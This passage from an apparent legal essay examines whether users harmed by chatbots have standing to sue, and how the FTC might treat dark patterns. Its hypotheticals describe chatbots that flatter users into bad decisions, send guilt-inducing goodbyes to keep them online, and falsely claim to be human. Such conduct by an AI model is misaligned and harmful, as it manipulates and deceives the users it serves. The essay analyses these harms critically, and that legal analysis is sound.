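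Those customers spent their time fixing a problem that somebody else had caused, and got nothing in return. Ben spends his extra fifteen minutes using the product, and presumably enjoys some of them. He can reply that he had decided to leave, so the company took time that he had already chosen to spend elsewhere. That argument is reasonable, but it goes further than the cases do, and he would need evidence that the messages kept him there.

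Paying more than a product was worth is a financial injury, so it needs no historical equivalent. The dispute is usually over whether the buyer overpaid. In *In re Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Products* (2018), a woman who had used up her baby powder said she would not have bought it had she known of an alleged cancer risk. She did not claim that the powder had failed to work or that she was likely to become ill. The Third Circuit held that she had received what she paid for. In *Debernardis v. IQ Formulations* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit allowed a suit over dietary supplements that allegedly contained a banned ingredient, because a product that is illegal to sell could be worth nothing.

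A chatbot subscriber's claim would probably fall between these cases. If the company promised candid advice and gave her flattery instead, she can argue that she did not get what she paid for. If it promised only a helpful assistant, and she used it happily for a year, her claim is close to that of the woman who bought the baby powder.

### Standing in chatbot cases

Judges have started to apply these rules to chatbots, so far mainly in disputes over data and copyright. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, describes *Thele v. Google*, a California federal ruling of July 2026. The plaintiffs complained that Google had switched on Gemini, its AI model, by default in Gmail and other services. They listed sensitive information that Gemini could have read but did not identify anything it had read. The judge held that this was not an injury. The judge also denied them standing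 to seek an injunction, because they could remove any future risk by turning the feature off.

News publishers had met a similar obstacle in New York when they sued OpenAI for removing copyright information from articles it used to train ChatGPT. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024) explains that they pointed to plagiarism by earlier versions of ChatGPT as a sign that the current version would plagiarize too. The judge found that they had no standing to seek either damages or an injunction.

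Both are trial-court rulings that other judges need not follow, and neither concerned flattery or dependence. Ben could meet the requirement in *Thele* to show actual events quite easily, because his chat history would contain every guilt trip. The point about the off switch is harder for him to answer, because he can delete the app whenever he likes. A dependent user has a better answer, because difficulty stopping is part of dependence, but she would have to prove she is dependent.

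### Whether the Court overrode Congress

Congress had given consumers the right to sue TransUnion, and a jury had found that the company broke the law wilfully. People still disagree about whether five justices should have overridden Congress's decision to let consumers sue.

Kavanaugh argued mainly from the separation of powers. Congress may recognise a real injury that the law used to ignore, but it may not "enact an injury into existence". Otherwise it could promise every American $100 whenever a business broke a pollution law. Private plaintiffs, who don't answer to voters, would then enforce the law in place of the executive branch. In a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, Pincus, Parasharami and colleagues (2022) defend the ruling on this ground and argue that courts at the founding also required concrete harm. Pincus and Parasharami had helped to write the Chamber's brief supporting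 TransUnion.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, read the history differently. He argued that plaintiffs had to show damage when they sued over a breach of a duty owed to the whole community, but not when the defendant had violated their individual rights. In 1790, the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums from infringers without proving financial loss. Thomas added that the Court did not introduce the phrase "injury in fact" until 1970. Justice Kagan, also dissenting, still required a real harm or a real risk of one, but thought judges should nearly always trust Congress to recognise it. In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, the privacy scholars Solove and Citron likewise object that the majority disregarded a right to sue that Congress had expressly granted.

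Thomas seems to have the stronger historical argument. Kavanaugh replies that Congress rarely let uninjured strangers sue before the twentieth century, but that doesn't really answer the copyright example, because a copyright holder is not a stranger. Kavanaugh's practical argument is stronger than his historical one. A legislature can rewrite almost any public duty as a personal right, and Thomas's approach does little to prevent that.

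If Congress gave each chatbot user a personal right to leave a conversation without a guilt trip, and $500 for each breach, Thomas would let Ben sue as soon as the app broke the rule. Kagan probably would too. Under the majority's approach, Ben would still need a concrete injury, and Congress's view would count in his favour but would not be enough by itself.

### State courts

Thomas suggested that TransUnion's victory might gain it little, because Article III binds only the federal courts. Consumers could bring the same federal claims in state courts, and the company would be unable to move them to federal court. A defendant seeking such a move must show that the federal court has jurisdiction, so a chatbot company would have to argue that its own user was injured.

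Most of the recent suits against OpenAI are in state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints from two days in October, 12 of them in state courts. The exception was a proposed class action about children's data. In an earlier complaint from Tech Justice Law (2025), an advocacy group, a ChatGPT user named Allan alleges mental health harms and cites the California constitution as the basis for the court's jurisdiction. Plaintiffs have many reasons to prefer state courts, including avoiding a dispute over Article III standing.

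States set their own conditions for suing, however. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then restricted private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The loss can be tiny. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's highest court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money by paying for them. Distress and wasted time do not meet this requirement.

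Anyone who sues for money under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act must show actual damages. Florida courts usually measure these as the difference in value between the product the seller promised and the one the buyer received, and exclude losses that result from using it. The Act's requirement for injunctions is looser, and "anyone aggrieved" by a violation may seek one.

### Where Ana, Ben and Carla could sue

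Ana has standing in federal court, because $20,000 is a concrete loss and she can plausibly trace it to the chatbot's praise. But she may still be unable to sue there, because a federal court needs a further basis to hear a state-law claim, usually that the parties are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Unless she finds a federal claim or joins a large class action, she will have to sue in state court. In California, she can probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law because she lost money, but a private plaintiff can generally recover only what the defendant took from her, and Ana's savings went to suppliers and a landlord. Florida's Act would probably exclude the $20,000 as a consequence of using the product. She would do better with an ordinary tort claim, if she can prove one.

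Ben's standing in federal court is doubtful. His best argument is that he lost time, and it would be stronger if the app had sent him notifications after he closed it. He can't sue under California's Unfair Competition Law while the app is free. Florida looks more promising, because he might count as "aggrieved" there and could ask a state judge to stop the guilt trips, which is the remedy he would want anyway.

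Carla has the weakest grounds for suing. American courts once heard suits over lost affection, and a few states still do, but the plaintiff is a deserted husband or wife who sues the person who lured the spouse away. A husband Carla had neglected would fit that role better than she would, and these suits never covered friends. If she pays for the chatbot and can show that its maker misled her about what she was buying, she could sue over the subscription fee in state court, and perhaps in federal court as part of a class. She probably could not sue over the friendships alone in federal court or under either state's consumer law.

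## Privacy harm and the loss of information one was owed

Privacy cases are the nearest precedent for behavioural harm from chatbots, because American courts have spent decades on losses much like Ben's. When a bank sells its customer list or a shop records every click on its website, millions of people each lose something small that has no market price. Many of them agreed to the terms of service, and many like the service. Citron and Solove observe in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that the results are often frustration, anxiety and inconvenience. Judges weigh these harms one person at a time, so they rarely consider the total.

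### What makes a harm a privacy harm

Ryan Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) sorts most privacy harms into two kinds. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, such as the unease of a tenant who thinks the landlord is listening. It doesn't require a real observer. People pay more for coffee on the honour system when a picture of eyes hangs over the collection box, and Calo concludes that even a robot can invade someone's solitude. Objective harm is the use of information about someone against them when they did not expect it or had no real choice about it. Identity theft is the standard example.

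Ben and Carla don't mind the chatbot's attention, so neither has suffered a subjective harm. Ben may have suffered an objective one, depending on whether the app's goodbyes use personal information about him. Calo distinguishes general facts, such as that attractive models help to sell cars, from facts about one customer's age, preferences or vulnerabilities. A guilt-inducing message that the app sends to everyone may be manipulative, but it does Ben no privacy harm. The message does harm his privacy if it draws on his having told the app that he dreads empty evenings, unless he understood and agreed to that use.

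According to Browning's *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026), companion apps need extensive personal details to work at all, and developers use the conversations to make the companions more engaging. The details that could be used against a user also let the app comfort him. Aggarwal's *Autonomy v Autonomy in Information* (2024) suggests regulating harmful uses of data rather than the processing itself, because a ban on drawing inferences about people would also lose the benefits of those inferences. Under such a rule, an app could remember that a user is lonely but could not use that fact to stop him from leaving.

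Citron and Solove's list is much broader. It has seven types of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms take six forms:

- coercion, which restricts someone's freedom to act or choose
- manipulation, which unduly influences what someone does or decides
- failure to inform, which leaves someone without the information to make a choice
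- thwarted expectations, such as a broken promise about personal data
- lack of control over one's own data
- chilling effects, which discourage people from doing lawful things

Citron and Solove list Ben's complaint by name. Their "failure to inform" category concerns information about a person's data and privacy rights, so it doesn't cover information about the merits of Ana's business plan. Relationship harm, in their sense, concerns trust that breaks when someone exposes a confidence, so Carla's lapsed friendships don't really fit that category either.

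Naming manipulation as a privacy harm has not helped plaintiffs much so far. Citron and Solove concede that few privacy suits have involved it. They cite the law professor Shaun Spencer, who doubts that a plaintiff could prove that a manipulative message caused the loss, since people react differently and may not notice its influence. María Angel and Calo raise a more basic objection in an article quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2023). They argue that privacy law has become the study of whatever courts and scholars call privacy, and has expanded to cover consumer manipulation. Their objection matters in federal court, where a new harm has to resemble one the law already recognized. Calling Ben's lost evenings a privacy harm won't help him there unless they resemble something the old privacy torts covered.

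### Distress and risk

At common law, juries in privacy and defamation cases could compensate people for intangible losses by awarding "general damages" for the harm that such a wrong normally does, without proof of any specific loss. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Doe v. Chao* that the Senate's version of the Privacy Act would have allowed these damages too, but Congress cut those words from the final law. Buck Doe therefore lost partly because of Congress's choice. He also had little evidence of harm. The appeals court had looked for physical symptoms, medical treatment, lost income or a change in his behaviour, and had only his own description of his distress.

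Stanmore Cooper, the plaintiff in *FAA v. Cooper*, had a more serious complaint. He was a private pilot who had hidden his HIV diagnosis from the aviation authorities, and investigators found him by comparing a list of 45,000 pilots with the government's disability records. He pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge, then sued over the sharing of his medical information. The trial court agreed that the government had broken the Privacy Act, but Cooper lost because he alleged only humiliation and severe distress. EPIC's *Supreme Court Limits Privacy Act Remedies* (2012) reports that Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Act was plainly meant to protect people from embarrassment and inconvenience as well as from substantial harm.

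The majority admitted that "actual damages" has no fixed meaning. Its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, mentions courts that had awarded money for distress under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, including one that did so for lost sleep, nervousness and frustration. If a legislature copies the phrase into a chatbot law without defining it, judges will have to decide whether it covers such distress.

Data breaches raise the separate problem of harm that may never happen. In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), an employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of colleagues' Social Security numbers around the company. The federal appeals court in New York considered whether anyone had deliberately targeted the data, whether any of it had already been misused, and whether it was the sort of data that enables fraud. It found the risk too slight for standing. One could adapt these factors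 to chatbots by asking whether the company designed the chatbot to have the effect, whether other users have already come to harm, and how vulnerable the plaintiff is. The comparison is imperfect because the danger in flattery depends on what the user does next, rather than on what a thief does. After *TransUnion*, the adapted test would help mainly plaintiffs seeking injunctions.

For very sensitive information, disclosure can be an injury by itself. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing*, report that the court accepted the unauthorised disclosure of health information as enough for standing. Some companion-app users could probably use that reasoning. Browning describes how a hacker stole a huge database of users' conversations with their companions, many of them sexually explicit, from the platform Muah.ai in 2024.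 Those users' complaint, however, would be about the leak, and it would be just as strong if the companion had done nothing wrong.

### Tracking cases

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020) is the most generous ruling for people with no financial loss. Facebook had used "Like" buttons on other companies' websites to track which pages people visited, even after they logged out of Facebook. The court held, in an opinion by Chief Judge Thomas, that losing control over personal information on this scale was a concrete injury.

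The opinion gave a second ground for standing. California law lets people claim profits that a company unjustly earned at their expense, even if they lost nothing themselves, and the court held that such a claim was enough. This ground would help Ben because he has no documented expense to present as a loss.

The same court has since become stricter. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the case about the pet-supply website, Judge Rakoff compared the recording of Ashley Popa's clicks to a shop clerk watching which aisles are popular. Intrusion upon seclusion, by contrast, covers a man who spends two weeks photographing his neighbour's bedroom through a telescope. Popa argued that any breach of a privacy statute should count as a concrete injury. Rakoff replied that the common law had "no free-roaming privacy right", only four separate torts. He did not overrule the Facebook decision,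 but he read it as depending on what Facebook had collected about those particular plaintiffs. In *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, Dempsey considers the court slightly more restrictive than some others.

Trial judges in California have applied *Popa* firmly. Inside Class Actions' *Article III Standing* describes a February 2026 ruling that even searches on sensitive health topics were not enough for standing without some sign that they concerned the searcher's own medical history. In August another judge dismissed a suit over more than 150 trackers on a health insurer's website because they had captured only generic browsing (Baker Donelson's *No Sensitive Data, No Standing*). *California Court Dismisses Amended Complaint in Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit* (Joachim, 2026) reports that a court also limited the unjust-profits argument to sensitive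 and personal information. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and its neighbours, takes a similar view. In May 2026 it ruled against eight people who had sued online retailers for recording their visits (Inside Class Actions' *Third Circuit Addresses Standing in Website Wiretapping Claims Again*, 2026).

Ben and Carla have a stronger case than any of these shoppers, because a confession of loneliness is much more private than a click on dog food. But they chose to tell the chatbot these things, which makes their case harder. The judges in the tracking cases asked mainly what a company had learned about the plaintiff, whereas Ben objects to what the company did with the information.

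A plaintiff who fails this test in federal court may still have a case in state court. In a suit against the retailer Harriet Carter Gifts, the Third Circuit found no concrete injury and ordered the wiretapping claim sent back to state court (Mealey's *Web Tracking Wiretap Case Remanded To State Court For Lack Of Standing*).

### Too many people to pay

*Popa* makes it harder to bring a class action over a small loss that a million people share, the kind of loss for which class actions seem best suited. In July 2026 a California judge refused to let a privacy suit against the advertising company Magnite proceed as a class action, because the court would have had to examine whether each member had suffered a concrete injury (Mayer Brown, *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification*, 2026). The users of Ben's app would probably face the same objection,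 because some of them resent the guilt-inducing messages, some ignore them, and some no doubt find them sweet.

Class members may receive no money even when their lawsuit succeeds. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* describes a $62 million settlement over location data in which all the money goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers and outside organisations. A divided Ninth Circuit panel approved it, reasoning that paying every class member was "infeasible".

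Citron and Solove think courts should require proof of harm only when it is relevant to the purpose of a suit. Compensation depends on how much someone lost, but deterrence doesn't, and Congress has often set fixed damages to reward people who sue to enforce the law. The majority's reasoning in *TransUnion* would rarely allow their approach in federal court.

### Two meanings of informational injury

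Lawyers use "informational injury" to mean two things. At the FTC, it usually means harm from the misuse of information about a person. In cases on standing, it means that a person did not receive information the law entitled them to.

In a September 2017 speech, Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chair, drew five types of injury from the agency's past cases: deception that subverts a consumer's choice, financial loss, danger to health or safety, unwarranted intrusion, and damage to reputation. The FTC held a workshop on the misuse of personal information that December, where speakers discussed examples such as medical identity theft and doxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment). They disagreed about whether a mere risk of injury should count. The staff's paper on the workshop, published in October 2018, summarised the discussion without adopting a definition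 of injury.

Critics such as TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favour light regulation, wanted the FTC to focus on harm it could measure. Their concern was reasonable, because almost any use of data will annoy somebody. Ben's loss would be much easier to measure than Carla's, because the app's maker could switch the messages off for half its users and compare how many minutes each group spends on the app. The FTC's cases against LabMD and Kochava, over patient records and location data, raise the same issue of measurement under the unfairness test.

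### Information the law entitles people to

The leading case on denied information is *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). In 1978 Havens Realty falsely told Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, that it had no apartments available near Richmond, Virginia, but told Kent Willis, a white man, that it did. Both were testers trying to expose discrimination and did not intend to rent. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue, because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information about housing whatever she planned to do with it. Willis had no such claim, because the company had told him the truth.

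*FEC v. Akins* (1998) extended the idea to a loss that every voter shared. A group of voters wanted the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organisation, to publish its donors and spending, as political committees must, but the Federal Election Commission decided that it did not have to. The Court held that the voters had standing because the information would have helped them evaluate candidates. It also held that an injury can be concrete even if a great many people suffer it, which helps plaintiffs whose losses are widely shared.

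*TransUnion* made such claims harder to bring. The company had told people about the terrorist alert in a separate letter, without the summary of rights that the law required. The Court found no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had even opened the letters, and said the others had identified no "downstream consequences". The Court did not overrule *Havens*, but it is not obvious how the two decisions fit together, because Coleman had not wanted a flat. The Court could have addressed this in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), in which a disabled woman had sued hundreds of hotels over missing accessibility information without planning to stay in them. She dropped her remaining suits, and the justices ended the case without deciding the question.

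The Third Circuit turned these rulings into a three-part test in *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022). A plaintiff must have not received information that the law entitled her to, must have suffered an adverse effect as a result, and must show that the effect relates to the interest Congress wanted to protect.

A duty to disclose can also be impossible to enforce. In *Long v. SEPTA* (2018), a transport authority rejected job applicants after background checks without giving them the reports or a statement of their rights. The Third Circuit let them sue over the missing reports but not over the missing statement, because they had evidently learned their rights in time to bring the case. Citron and Solove object that nobody could then enforce the duty to provide the statement, since people who don't know their rights won't sue and people who sue must have known them. A chatbot user can avoid this problem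 if she learned the truth too late to use it, as Ana would if she had already spent the $20,000 when she discovered that her chatbot praises nearly every plan.

### Whether flattery withholds anything

Ana would easily satisfy the second part of the *RealPage* test, because she lost money. She fails the first because no general law entitles her to a candid opinion of her business plan from a chatbot or a relative. *Havens* doesn't give her that right either. The Fair Housing Act forbids lying about a specific fact, such as whether a flat is vacant, while "great idea" is a judgement that reasonable people might share.

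A legislature could create the missing entitlement by requiring companies to test how often their chatbots praise weak plans and to show users the result. If the company behind Ana's chatbot hid a bad result, she could argue that she would otherwise have discounted the praise, and her claim would fit all three parts of the legal test. She would still need evidence that she would have read the result and acted on it. A law requiring candid opinions instead of facts like these would be much harder to apply and would invite stronger First Amendment objections.

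Ben could use a similar law if it required his app to disclose that its sad goodbyes were meant to keep him online. Carla is harder to help because it is difficult to name a fact she lacks. She knows that she is talking to a machine and roughly how long she spends on it.

### Companion-chatbot laws

States have started to write such duties into law. JCOTS counts 16 states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July, out of more than 30 that considered them. Most of the new laws address dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten have specific provisions for minors.

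California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for customer-service bots and some others. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for handling suicidal users. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

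California's SB 243 lets anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. State courts may have to take up the federal dispute over concrete injury, because California's highest court held in *Kwikset* that the same phrase in the Unfair Competition Law had its federal meaning. But SB 243 doesn't require lost money or property, as the Unfair Competition Law does, so a claim based on distress or wasted time has a better chance under SB 243.

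The disclosure duty could matter a great deal to someone who is actually deceived. Browning describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet it in March 2025, fell on the way, and died three days later. An informational claim in a case like his would have obvious downstream consequences.

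SB 243 does very little for the three invented users. None of them thinks the chatbot is human, and the break reminders don't apply because all three are adults. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. That provision might have covered Ben's app, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

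New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell all users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, but only once a day, and must be repeated at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Carla stops after two hours, so she would see only the first notice. The law also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so enforcement avoids the question of what any one user lost.

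Oregon's SB 1546, passed in 2026, lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. Washington's HB 2225, passed the same year and effective in January 2027, addresses conduct much closer to what Ben complains of. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors, including excessive praise meant to create attachment and simulated distress when a user tries to leave. If Ben were fifteen, his app's goodbyes would be close to a clear violation. He might still be unable to sue, because the law relies on Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which requires private plaintiffs, but not the state's attorney general, to show an injury to their "business or property".

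## Substantial consumer injury and the dark-patterns cases

Ben cannot add other people's lost evenings to his own claim, but a regulator can count the losses of many consumers together. The FTC polices businesses under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Deception means misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC can prove it without showing that anyone lost money. A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone, but the FTC then has to prove an injury.

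### The unfairness test

In the 1970s the FTC used its unfairness power against practices it considered contrary to "public policy", rather than focusing on injury. In a 2003 speech, Howard Beales, then the agency's head of consumer protection, called this a misuse of the power. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television adverts for sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board scoffed that this would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

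The 1980 policy statement, a letter from all five commissioners to two senators, made injury the main test. Congress wrote that test into section 5(n) of the Act in 1994. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

Public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be the main basis for it. In 1980 the commissioners also dropped an older standard that condemned "unethical or unscrupulous" conduct in its own right. A commissioner who finds Ben's app creepy therefore still has to show how it harms people.

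The commissioners were wary of emotional harm because they did not want to ban adverts merely for offending some viewers. But in a footnote, the FTC wrote that emotional effects "might possibly be considered" in an extreme case with clear tangible injury. Its example was a law against harassing late-night phone calls from debt collectors. Ben's guilt is much milder than the distress such a call causes, but it is closer to that than to a viewer's annoyance at a vulgar advert. The tangible injury would have to be his lost time.

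### Adding up small losses

The pest-control company Orkin promised customers that the annual fee for renewing their termite guarantee would never rise, then raised it on about 207,000 contracts. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $34 a contract. In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding of substantial injury. The court could consider the total loss across all customers, even though few of them would have sued over $34.

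Ben's loss can be added up the same way if someone puts a price on his time. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, his 91 hours a year are worth about $660, and a million users like him would lose about $660 million a year.

That figure is too high, because Ben gets something for his time. Suppose he would value an hour of his evening at $7.25 and gets $5 worth of enjoyment from an extra hour with the app. His net loss is then $2.25 an hour, and the total falls to about $205 million. If a test showed that the messages added only a minute and a half a day on average, the total would be about $20 million, still nearly three times what Orkin took. But if most users get $8 worth of enjoyment from the extra hour, they have lost nothing.

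The calculation assumes that lost time counts as an injury. The FTC and the courts have counted it in several cases, but usually alongside lost money. No court appears to have held that lost leisure alone is a substantial injury.

### From Neovi to Kochava

Neovi ran Qchex, a website where people could create and send cheques without properly proving that the bank account was theirs. Accounts that Neovi later froze for fraud had issued cheques for more than $400 million. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found substantial injury even though banks had reimbursed some victims. Those victims had still spent time, trouble and money getting reimbursed.

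Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm. The court held the company responsible anyway, because the fraud was a predictable result of how it had built the site. A chatbot company could similarly argue that Ana chose to invest, and the FTC would answer that people predictably act on praise. Unlike Ana, though, Neovi's victims had no part in the decision that harmed them.

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took details of more than 619,000 payment cards, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC's complaint counted unreimbursed charges, lost access to credit and the time customers spent dealing with the fraud as injury. The trial judge doubted that non-monetary harm was excluded as a matter of law, but didn't need to decide. On appeal, Wyndham argued that the FTC could then also sue supermarkets that were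 "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". The Third Circuit replied in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped would hardly deserve immunity. Wyndham later settled.

The FTC's case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, involved no such losses. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file containing about 9,300 patients' information, including Social Security numbers and medical test codes. Nobody identified a patient who had suffered identity theft, and the FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision. They held that exposing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury in itself, and that a practice could be "likely" to cause injury when the chance of harm was low but the harm would be very large.

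The Eleventh Circuit put the order on hold later that year and doubted both points, particularly that section 5(n) covers intangible harm. Its final decision, *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), left them unresolved. The court assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair but cancelled the order because it required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. The judges also thought that a finding of unfairness needs a basis in established law, such as a statute or the common law.

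Both parts of the LabMD decision matter for chatbots. The doctrine of undue influence might supply the established law that a case about Ben's app would need. An order to stop sending messages after a user says goodbye would be specific enough to enforce, but an order to stop being sycophantic would probably be too vague, as the order against LabMD was.

In 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker that sold the locations of mobile phones. A buyer could use the data to follow a phone from an abortion clinic to a private house. In 2023 Judge Winmill, in Idaho, accepted that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury, but dismissed the complaint. He found that the FTC had not shown that stalking or discrimination was likely, and that the data revealed private facts only by inference. The FTC amended its complaint to describe how Kochava linked locations to names, home addresses and traits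 such as ethnicity. In February 2024 the judge allowed the amended complaint to proceed.

*Kochava* helps the FTC more than *LabMD* does, but it is only a trial court's ruling on whether a complaint could proceed. It also concerned the exposure of personal data to strangers, whereas Ben objects to what his own app does with his attention.

### Injury without lost money

The FTC has treated non-financial harm as substantial when it was severe. It sued the operators of MyEx, a website that published intimate pictures of people without their consent, often with their names and employers, and sometimes charged hundreds of dollars to remove the pictures. In 2018 a court shut the site down and ordered its operators to pay more than $2 million. The FTC also brought cases against makers of stalkerware, software that lets one person secretly monitor another's phone. It alleged that stalkers and abusers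 used such products to inflict emotional abuse and physical violence, and in 2021 it banned the maker of SpyFone from the surveillance business.

Judges have tested few of these theories, because most such cases end in settlements or default judgments. One exception is *FTC v. Accusearch* (2007), about a website that sold people's telephone records. A federal judge in Wyoming found that the resulting emotional harms were real and substantial.

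The case closest to chatbots is one of two that the FTC settled with Epic Games, maker of the online game Fortnite, in December 2022. Epic had switched on live voice and text chat by default, including for children and teenagers, whom it matched with strangers. The FTC alleged that some of these young players were bullied, threatened and harassed, and that strangers exposed them to traumatising subjects such as suicide. The FTC called the default setting unfair, and Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers.

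Epic also paid $275 million in that case, but as a penalty under the children's privacy law. The remedy for the unfairness claim was a change in the settings. The case shows that the FTC will treat a default setting as the cause of a psychological injury, but the victims were young and their experiences were much worse than a chatbot's sad goodbye.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. The FTC staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022) describes designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. A familiar example is "confirmshaming", which makes the user click something like "No thanks, I hate saving money" to refuse an offer. Ben's app does much the same, with a longer message, when he tries to leave.

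Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told nearly 2,000 American adults that they had been signed up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The site recommended accepting, and people who refused had to state that they did not want to protect their data. In a third group, people who tried to refuse also had to sit through screens about identity theft, with a timer that kept them from skipping ahead.

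| Design | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Raising the price did not significantly change how many people accepted. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its design is harmless.

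In a second experiment, the researchers tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language, the category closest to Ben's goodbyes, worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act immediately did not work.

The control group makes these results useful as evidence of injury. Of every 100 people who saw the aggressive version, about 42 accepted, and about 11 would have accepted anyway. The design therefore changed the decision of about 31 people. Nobody can tell which 31 of the 42 they were, which would be a serious problem if they sued individually, but the FTC only needs the total. However, the experiments tested a single decision about money, whereas a companion app's influence builds up over months.

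The three best-known settlements over dark patterns rest on different legal grounds. In its billing case against Epic, the FTC alleged unfairness. Fortnite players could buy items with one press of a button, and the confusing buttons led people to pay while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without a parent's approval. Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company. The FTC counted both the unauthorised charges and the loss of access to content people had paid for as injury. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds.

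Credit Karma, a personal finance company, told users that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. Almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The company's own experiments had shown that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than a more accurate phrase. The FTC alleged deception in 2022 and settled for $3 million. It said the failed applications had wasted people's time and damaged their credit scores. The FTC later sent about 51,000 people roughly $50 each.

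This is the closest the FTC has come to paying people for lost time. It doesn't establish that lost time is a substantial injury, because the FTC doesn't have to prove substantial injury in a deception case.

Amazon's case was by far the largest. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The cancellation process, which Amazon staff called "Iliad" after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. The injury was the subscription fees. The complaint included an unfairness claim but relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about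 $43 each.

Under ROSCA, the FTC does not have to prove substantial injury and can seek penalties for a first violation. Unfairness claims bring in less money. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that since the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency cannot get refunds under the provision it normally used to sue in federal court. It can still seek them by slower routes or in a settlement. A companion app that makes a paying subscriber argue with her virtual boyfriend before she can cancel may well violate ROSCA. ROSCA does not help Ben, because he pays nothing.

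The FTC has also continued to bring unfairness claims over designs that affect children. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the FTC's case against the developers of Genshin Impact included a claim that the game's design obscured how much real money minors were spending. In all these cases except Credit Karma's, however, the main injury was that people were charged money without properly agreeing to it. Nobody has yet shown that the FTC could win if a design's only harm was to take up users' attention.

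### Whether users could avoid the harm

Courts treat an injury as reasonably avoidable if consumers had reason to expect it and the means to avoid it. The case against Ben's app is vulnerable on this point, because he can close the app whenever he likes and, after the first week, knows exactly what will happen when he says goodbye. His situation differs from that of customers at the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen refused to let people leave the room until they had signed a contract, a tactic the commissioners condemned in 1980.

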